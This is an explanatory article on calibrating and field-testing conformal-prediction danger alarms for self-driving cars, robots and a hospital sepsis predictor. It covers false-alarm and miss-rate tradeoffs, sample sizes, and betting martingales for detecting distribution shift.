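A system that checks for danger several times a second can give many false alarms in a row for one misjudged situation, but the driver experiences them as one. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted events instead of frames in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Their RiskMonitor is a small neural network that works alongside a planner, a larger network that turns camera images into a path for the car. RiskMonitor uses the planner's internal signals and predictions for other road users to estimate whether the path will lead to a collision within three seconds.

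A "collision" in this test is a planned path that comes within one metre of where another road user went in the recording. No cars actually collided. The planned paths produced a new "collision" about every half minute.

The researchers treated a run of consecutive alarms as one alarm event. They counted it as false if no collision moment occurred during the run or in the three seconds after it. They also grouped consecutive collision moments into episodes. They counted an episode as caught if the monitor raised an alarm at any time from three seconds before it began until it ended, so an alarm could count even if it came too late to help.

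They tested the monitor with four planners on 150 nuScenes scenes held out from its training. They set each threshold to produce a chosen number of false alarms, so the monitor has no guaranteed limit on its miss rate. The table shows the share of collision episodes caught by the better of the monitor's two versions.

| Planner | One false alarm every 2 minutes | One every minute | Two every minute |
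|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53% | 69% | 84% |
| VAD | 34% | 46% | 71% |
| GenAD | 48% | 69% | 77% |
| SparseDrive | 54% | 58% | 73% |

Even with 30 false alarms an hour, the monitor missed at least about half of the episodes. To get near a target miss rate of 5%, it would have to allow more than 120 false alarms an hour. If a real danger occurred once every 100 hours, 30 false alarms an hour would mean 3,000 false alarms for each real danger.

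A driver might tolerate one false alarm an hour, but the 150 scenes last only 50 minutes. If false alarms occur independently, a monitor with a true rate of one an hour would average 0.83 false alarms in that time and give none 43% of the time. A test with no false alarms in 50 minutes would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below 3.6 an hour. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one an hour would take three hours without a false alarm, and measuring a rate near one an hour to within 20% would take roughly 100 hours of driving. Xiong and colleagues write that they would need much longer recordings and that their results do not show the monitor is ready for use.

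Counting false alarm events can also mislead, because neighbouring alarms can merge into one when the threshold drops. The number of events may then fall while the alarm sounds for longer. An alarm that never stopped would produce just one event per scene. The event count is therefore meaningful only alongside the share of time that the alarm is on.

Xiong and colleagues also used the monitor to brake a simulated car to a standstill. In scenarios designed to cause collisions, the better version of the monitor reduced the collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%. Because every scenario was dangerous, the experiment could not measure how often the car would stop unnecessarily in ordinary traffic. The braking thresholds flagged 6% to 20% of safe moments in the scenes the researchers used to choose them, which suggests that the car would do so very often.

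### Limiting false alarms instead of misses

Some robotics researchers use conformal prediction to limit false alarms rather than misses, because they have too few recorded failures to calibrate on. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) point out in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that causing failures on purpose would endanger the robot and its surroundings, and that a robot can fail in too many ways to record them all. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe a single trained robot that failed in six different ways at the simple task of placing a square on a peg.

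Both teams calibrate on successful runs alone. They score how unusual the robot's observations or how uncertain its actions are, and set an alarm threshold that can change during a run. If a new successful run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, the probability of any alarm during it is at most a chosen level δ. With δ at 5%, a robot that completes 200 successful runs a day would have false alarms in at most ten of them on average. This guarantee does not limit the share of failures that the method misses.

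Römer and colleagues tested their detector, FIPER, on two tasks with real robots, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair. Its balanced accuracy was 0.85 for the rope and 0.96 for the chair. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without an alarm. Since neither share can exceed 100%, FIPER must have caught at least 70% of the failures with the rope and at least 92% with the chair.

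These results come from a simpler type of threshold that the false alarm bound doesn't cover. Over all five tasks, three of them simulated, this threshold caught 91% of failures but gave false alarms in 35% of successful runs. A threshold that the bound does cover caught 72% and gave false alarms in 16%. Even 16% is well above the chosen levels of δ, which ranged from 1% to 10%. One likely reason is that the researchers changed objects and starting positions in many test runs, so those runs were no longer exchangeable with the calibration runs. On the real robots, they also had only ten successful runs per task. By the same arithmetic as for misses, ten runs cannot support a limit below 1/11, or about 9%, unless the alarm never sounds.

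Xu and colleagues used a real two-armed robot to fold a towel and to clean up a spill. With the best-performing score chosen for each setting, the detectors' balanced accuracy averaged about 74%, which means they caught at least 48% of failures on average. When the towel started crumpled with an unfamiliar spatula beside it, or was a new colour, thresholds set on ordinary runs sometimes flagged nearly every successful run. Some of these runs were slow and jerky, and Xu and colleagues suggest that they should perhaps count as failures. Even so, a bound on false alarms depends on exchangeability just as much as a bound on misses does.

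Researchers can collect failures when a failure does little damage. For *SAFE* (2025), a team had a robot arm attempt 13 everyday tasks, such as closing a drawer, and recorded 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. They trained a failure detector on both kinds of run from some of the tasks and tested it on the others, but still set the alarm threshold from successful runs.

The detector was much worse at separating failures from successes on the real robot than in simulation. On new tasks, a failed run scored higher than a successful one at most 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier example, a threshold with a 5% false alarm rate would catch only about 13% of failures. A threshold set with failed runs to give a 5% miss rate would cause false alarms in about 87% of successful runs. The false alarm rate also exceeded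 its intended limit on three of the study's five benchmarks, probably because the new tasks differed from those used for calibration.

For a car, a strict limit on false alarms is easier to calibrate than a strict limit on misses, because most driving is safe. A limit of one false alarm in 19,000 windows requires at least 18,999 safe windows, or about 106 hours of driving. Successive windows from one drive are correlated, so the team would need many more hours from separate drives. If the resulting threshold is higher than the one calibrated on dangerous events, the two guarantees conflict, as in the two-class construction from the first section. The team then has to improve the score or relax a target.

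### A price for each miss

A designer can decide how many false alarms an avoided miss is worth, instead of fixing either error rate. In their weather study, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal propose letting the user set this number, λ.

Suppose that a detection has probability p of being a real object. If the system discards it, the expected cost of a miss is λp, measured in false alarms. If the system keeps it, the expected cost of a false alarm is 1 − p. Keeping the detection is at least as good when 1 − p ≤ λp, which is the same as

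p ≥ 1/(1 + λ).

With λ = 4, the system keeps every detection that has at least a 20% chance of being real. With λ = 19, it keeps those with at least a 5% chance, and with λ = 99, those with at least 1%.

A miss target also implicitly sets how many false alarms the user accepts to avoid each additional miss. We can estimate this number from Sandireddy's results. Suppose that one image in 1,000 from a fire camera shows fire or smoke. For YOLOv8n with the highest-confidence score, lowering the miss target from 10% to 5% then adds about 200 false alarms for each additional dangerous image caught. Lowering it from 5% to 1% adds about 1,800. A user who would accept 500 false alarms to avoid one miss should therefore lower the target to 5% but not to 1%.

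The dial needs no weather label, because the probability that a detection is real should already reflect fog or darkness. But a detector's confidence score is usually not an accurate probability, and bad weather can make it less accurate. Suppose that in fog, a detector assigns a probability of 2% to faint shapes that are real 10% of the time. With λ = 19, the system discards them all when it should keep them. Unlike a conformal threshold calibrated on images of fog, the dial gives no guarantee against this. The dial's advantage is clearest at night, when a 20% miss target in the same study required 43 to 117 false alarms per image. A user who finds that too many can use the dial to accept more misses instead.

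## How to design a field test that the bound could fail

A field test has to keep the data in the order they arrive. A team computes the threshold from past events, takes the system onto the road and counts how many new dangerous events it misses. Unlike a random split, this test can produce a miss rate well above the target.

### The protocol

Suppose a company records 59 independent dangerous events over a summer and promises to miss at most 5% of such events. It therefore sets its threshold at the third-lowest of the 59 scores. It could test the promise the next winter as follows.

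1. Freeze the model and the threshold. Any change to either, including online updating, starts a new test.
2. Write down what counts as a dangerous event and how early a warning must come to count as a catch. The people who label the events should not see the alarms.
3. Set a cut-off date. Calibrate only on events before it and test only on drives after it.
4. Choose the test routes in advance, including any new cities and weather that the promise is supposed to cover.
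5. Run the alarms silently, so that warnings don't change the outcomes.
6. Search for dangerous events without using the alarms, because a search that starts from the alarms will never find a miss.
7. Count at most one event per drive, so that the events are close to independent.
8. Fix the number of events to collect and the number of misses that would count as a failure.
9. Report the miss rate and the false alarms per hour, overall and for each condition chosen beforehand.

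A company has to make these choices before it sees the results, because each one can change the outcome. If it defines danger after seeing the misses, it can choose a definition that excludes them.

Freezing the model also keeps the evidence interpretable, because a model that continues to adapt in use can produce different scores even when the roads have not changed. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines monitors for such models, where the monitor checks scores produced by the model under test.

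Finding the events is likely to take the most time. If a dangerous event occurs once every 100 hours, finding 59 of them means reviewing about 5,900 hours of driving, which would take one person watching at normal speed about three working years. Software can shorten the search, but it must not miss the same events as the system under test.

### How many events and hours

A company trying to show that its miss rate is low needs a different test from a critic trying to show that it is high. As calculated earlier, the company needs 59 independent events without a miss to show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 5%, or 299 to show that it is below 1%.

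A system has to be much better than promised to pass such a test reliably. If its true miss rate is 2%, it has only a 30% chance of catching 59 events in a row. For an 80% chance, its true miss rate must be about 0.4%.

The critic instead assumes that the true miss rate is at most 5% and looks for more misses than chance would explain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a system that misses 10% of events, the critic needs about 150 events by the usual normal approximation, or 169 by the exact binomial calculation. With 169 events, a system fails the test if it misses 14 or more. A system with a true miss rate of exactly 5% would fail 4.5% of the time.

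| Purpose of the test | Independent events | Result required | Hours at one event per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a miss rate below 5% | 59 | No misses | 5,900 |
| Show a miss rate below 1% | 299 | No misses | 29,900 |
| Reject a promised 5% when the true rate is 10% | 169 | At least 14 misses | 16,900 |
| Reject a promised 5% when the true rate is 15% | 52 | At least 6 misses | 5,200 |
| Reject a promised 5% when the true rate is 20% | 27 | At least 4 misses | 2,700 |

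A hundred cars, each driven two hours a day, would cover 5,900 hours in a month and 16,900 in about 12 weeks. This is feasible for a manufacturer but probably not for most university groups. Smaller excesses are much harder to detect. Distinguishing 7.5% from 5% takes about 540 events by the normal approximation.

Many results will settle neither question. With seven misses in 100 events, for example, a 90% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 3% to 13%. This result doesn't establish either the company's claim that it keeps its promise or the critic's claim that it doesn't.

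The same hours also allow a precise estimate of the false alarm rate. A system that raises one false alarm an hour would raise about 5,900 during the 59-event test. At one per 100 hours, it would raise about 59, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 25% if the alarms are independent.

### Results for each condition

The company should also test each condition separately, because the overall error rate can look acceptable even when the alarm fails in one condition. An alarm that misses every dangerous event in fog can still meet a 5% target for missed events if fog accounts for 5% of the events.

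Each condition needs its own sample. If fog accounts for one dangerous event in ten, collecting 59 events in fog takes about 59,000 hours of ordinary driving. The company would have to send cars out on foggy days and report those drives separately so that they don't distort the overall rate.

Testing many conditions also makes a false failure more likely. If a company tests ten conditions, each with a 5% risk of a false failure, the risk of at least one is about 40%. The company can keep the total risk within 5% by allowing only 0.5% for each condition, but each condition then needs more events.

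*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find weak spots that nobody listed beforehand. The method trains a second, smaller model on a limited set of new labelled cases to predict where the original model will be wrong. A company could use such a model to choose the conditions for its next test, but not to change the groups in a test whose results it has already seen.

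### What a failure would mean

If the winter test finds 14 misses in 169 events, that is good evidence that the company's threshold misses more than 5% of dangerous events, and the company should not keep using it while promising a miss rate of at most 5%. But the result does not refute the conformal guarantee, which bounds the miss rate averaged over calibration sets. As the section on random splits showed, about 43% of thresholds calibrated on 59 events have a true miss rate above 5% even when exchangeability holds.

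A test of exchangeability has to allow for this bad luck. If the 59 summer events and the 169 winter events are exchangeable, every way of interleaving the two groups in order of score is equally likely, and 14 or more misses would occur about 17% of the time. The company would need at least 20 misses, which would occur 4.3% of the time, to reject exchangeability at the 5% level. With 14 to 19 misses, the threshold fails but the events may still be exchangeable.

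Repeating the procedure at many sites separates the two questions better, because lucky and unlucky calibration sets tend to cancel out. Suppose 20 cities each calibrate on 59 local dangerous events and test on 100 later ones. Under exchangeability, the average miss rate should be 5%, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points. An average above 6.3% would count against exchangeability, and the test would usually detect a true average of about 7%. This design requires 3,180 dangerous events, or 318,000 hours of data if one event occurs every 100 hours.

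The calculation treats the cities as independent. If they all test during the same unusually harsh winter, a high average shows that the assumption failed that year but gives little evidence of how often it fails. Starting the tests in different seasons and years would reduce this problem.

Before attributing the excess misses to road conditions, the company should check its code on random splits of the pooled summer and winter events. If the average miss rate returns to 5%, the excess probably came from chance or from a real difference between summer and winter. A count of 20 or more makes chance unlikely.

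### Checking results as they arrive

A company that runs silent alarms for months will want to check the results before the end, if only for safety. But an ordinary statistical test limits the risk of a false conclusion only when it is run once, at a planned sample size. Each extra check raises that risk, and if the checks never stop, a system that misses exactly 5% will eventually fail one.

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) use a simulation to show that repeatedly checking a confidence limit raises the risk of error. They simulated flips of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and computed a lower confidence limit for that rate, with a 10% risk of error. At any single sample size, the ordinary limit was wrong about 10% of the time, as intended. When they recomputed it as new flips came in, the share of runs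 with at least one wrong limit soon rose above 10%. A team can correct for this by dividing the permitted 10% among its checks, but the limits become much looser.

A test martingale avoids the problem by turning the test into a betting game. *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line* (2012) describes a player who starts with a capital of 1, bets on a sequence of events and never risks bankruptcy. If the hypothesis being tested is true, the bets are fair and the player cannot expect to gain, so a large profit is evidence against the hypothesis.

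To test a promised miss rate of 5%, let a critic start with $1. Before each dangerous event, the critic bets one nineteenth of the current capital that the system will miss it, at odds of 19 to 1. A miss doubles the capital, and a catch multiplies it by 18/19. If the miss rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is

0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 18/19 = 1,

so the game is fair. If the rate is lower, the critic loses money on average. After 50 events, the critic would have the following capital.

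| Misses in 50 events | Capital |
|---|---|
| 2 | $0.30 |
| 3 | $0.63 |
| 5 | $2.81 |
| 7 | $12.52 |
| 8 | $26.43 |

The critic declares a failure as soon as the capital reaches $20. By Ville's inequality, if the promise is true, the probability that this ever happens is at most 1/20, however often the critic looks. If the probability were higher, a critic who started with $1 and stopped at $20 would have more than $1 on average, which a fair game does not allow.

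If the true miss rate is 10%, this strategy reaches $20 after roughly 150 events on average, which is about as many as the fixed test needs. If the true rate is 20%, it takes about 35 events, so the critic can stop much sooner when the system is very bad.

A bar lower than 20 is enough if the critic commits to stopping at a fixed time. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) calculates such a bar for a test of exchangeability that ends after 200 observations. With that bar, the error rate is about right at 200 observations but exceeds its limit if monitoring continues. A bar of 20 keeps the error rate within its limit however long the test runs, but it detects fewer real failures.

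A confidence sequence gives an updated estimate of the miss rate throughout the test instead of a pass-or-fail result. The critic plays a separate game against every possible miss rate and rules out a rate once the money in its game reaches $20. The remaining rates form an interval that, with 95% confidence, contains the true rate at every moment of the test.

Podkopaev and Ramdas raise an alert when the lower end of this interval exceeds a limit. The limit can be the error rate measured before deployment plus a tolerance, or a fixed number such as 5%. Their method ignores harmless shifts. On photographs with three strengths of artificial fog, only the thickest fog consistently reduced coverage by more than the tolerated five percentage points. One version also works if conditions keep changing; it then tracks the average error rate so far. All versions need the true outcomes for at least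 some cases, though these may arrive late.

### Betting against exchangeability

The game above tests one threshold. To test the exchangeability assumption, the critic can bet on where each new danger score will rank among the earlier ones. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) reviews this method, which uses conformal martingales. For each dangerous event, the critic computes p, the share of events so far that score lower, using a random number to break ties, including the event's tie with itself. If the events are exchangeable, the values of p are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

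A critic who suspects that winter events score lower than summer ones bets on small values of p. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use simple bets of this kind, and one of them multiplies the capital by 1.5 − p. If p is evenly spread, the average multiplier is 1. Suppose that the first four winter events have p-values of 0.10, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.20. The capital grows from $1 to

1.4 × 1.2 × 1.45 × 1.3 = $3.17.

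If p stayed at 0.10, the capital would pass $20 at the ninth event. In practice, the signal weakens as winter events join the comparison, because the next one then looks less unusual.

Vovk suggests retraining a model when the martingale's capital becomes large. For monitoring that lasts years, he describes versions of the test that limit how often false alerts occur instead of the chance of ever having one. These suit a fleet, because an ordinary martingale can lose most of its capital during a long quiet period and then recover slowly when conditions change.

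Such a monitor can react to harmless changes. In one experiment on medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of people after the 500th test case. Coverage rose, yet the ordinary conformal martingale raised an alert. Their weighted version did not. It estimates how the inputs have changed and reweights the calibration cases to match, so only changes that the weights do not account for count toward an alert.

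In tests where the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, the weighted and ordinary martingales both detected the change after 115 to 192 cases on average, depending on the dataset. Podkopaev and Ramdas's sequential test, with the same 1% limit on false alerts, took 475 to 813. If a dangerous event occurs once in 100 hours, even 115 cases would take 11,500 hours to collect.

The weighted method has the extra condition that each new case may depend on which values came before but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues added this condition after finding an error in earlier versions of their theorem. Consecutive frames of a drive violate the condition because each frame depends mostly on the one just before it.

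A method that needs no labels can react much sooner. In *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022) train a small neural network to predict which of two samples is more recent. If the data are exchangeable, the network is right half the time, however good it is. Each correct prediction multiplies the capital by about 1.46, and each wrong one multiplies it by about 0.54. The system raises an alert when the capital reaches 100, which takes at least 13 correct predictions. This threshold limits the probability of a false alert to 1%.

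The researchers tested the method on simulated camera images from an aircraft taxiing along a runway as day turned into night. It raised an alert after 14 evening runs on average. A standard conformal martingale took 161 runs and failed to detect the change in 34 of 100 trials. In 300 trials without a shift, the new method gave two false alerts. In a laboratory test, a floating robot repeatedly steered towards a docking target that the researchers gradually covered with white strips. The method raised an alert at run 21, and the robot first failed at run 30.

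Luo and colleagues use one random image per run to avoid correlated samples. A car company could do the same with one sample per drive, without waiting for dangerous events. An alert would show that the drives have changed, but not that the miss rate has risen, so it would be most useful as a signal to start labelling new events.

The absence of an alert does not prove exchangeability. In *Conformal Blindness*, Szabadváry (2026) simulated two shifts in a pair of related variables. A shift that moved both averages from 0 to 2 drove the monitor's capital above 10²⁵⁵. A much larger shift, which moved the averages to 20 and 10, had no effect on the monitor because it preserved the relation between the variables, and the score measured only that relation. *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026) proves more generally that, for independent data, the monitor cannot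 detect a shift that leaves the distribution of scores unchanged.

Szabadváry points out that the predictions remain valid after such a shift. For an alarm, if the distribution of dangerous events' scores stays the same, so does the share below the threshold, which is the miss rate. A change in the overall miss rate therefore implies a change in that distribution, which a monitor that bets on these scores can in principle detect, though it may need many events. The monitor may still not detect a rise in misses in fog if an improvement elsewhere offsets it, or a rise in false alarms.

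### Alarms in use

The closest example of a conformal alarm in real use comes from medicine. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a neural network that uses hospital records to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. COMPOSER uses conformal prediction to recognise unfamiliar patients. It compares each patient's data with two stored sets of examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. If the data fit neither set, it reports "indeterminate" and makes no prediction.

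This step reduces false alarms but does not limit misses. The researchers set the alarm threshold separately, so that the system flagged 80% of the hourly records in the period before sepsis in their training data. They then tested the system with the same threshold on later patients at the same health system and on patients from another one.

| Test patients | Share of pre-sepsis hours flagged, emergency department | Share of pre-sepsis hours flagged, intensive care |
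|---|---|---|
| Later patients, same health system | 80.0% | 79.3% |
| Another health system | 70.5% | 78.9% |

The threshold still worked on later patients and in the other health system's intensive care units, but in its emergency departments the share of hours missed rose from 20% to 29.5%. Those departments had 14,454 patients with sepsis, too many for chance to explain the difference. The warning system missed 9.5% of patients there entirely, compared with 4.0% of the later emergency patients at the original health system. These results show why a field test needs new places as well as later dates, although they did not come from a test of a conformal miss bound.

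UC San Diego Health began using COMPOSER, a sepsis prediction model, in two emergency departments in December 2022. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues compared 5,065 patients with sepsis before the launch with 1,152 in the five months after it (*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, 2024). Of the later patients, 9.5% died in hospital, while a statistical model based on the earlier period predicted 11.4%. The 95% interval for the reduction runs from 0.3 to 3.5 percentage points. The study was not randomised, and only one of the two hospitals had a significant reduction when analysed separately.

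The hospital had first run the system silently while doctors reviewed its output. They used the reviews to adjust the algorithm, so this stage was development and not a test of a fixed system. After the launch, the team checked the system's sensitivity every two weeks and planned to retrain it if performance fell below set limits, which had not happened by the time of the study. A confidence sequence would suit such repeated checks. The study's main results concern deaths and treatment, not whether a conformal bound held.

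Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built another conformal tool for patients with sepsis but tested it only on past records (*Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor to Predict Sepsis Mortality*).

None of the driving studies discussed so far is such a field test. Luo and colleagues' warning system, the Waymo monitor and the weather study all used existing recordings, and Xiong and colleagues also used a simulator. Manufacturers may have run such tests without publishing them. On the published evidence, nobody has fixed a conformal alarm threshold in advance, tested it on the road and counted the dangerous events it missed.
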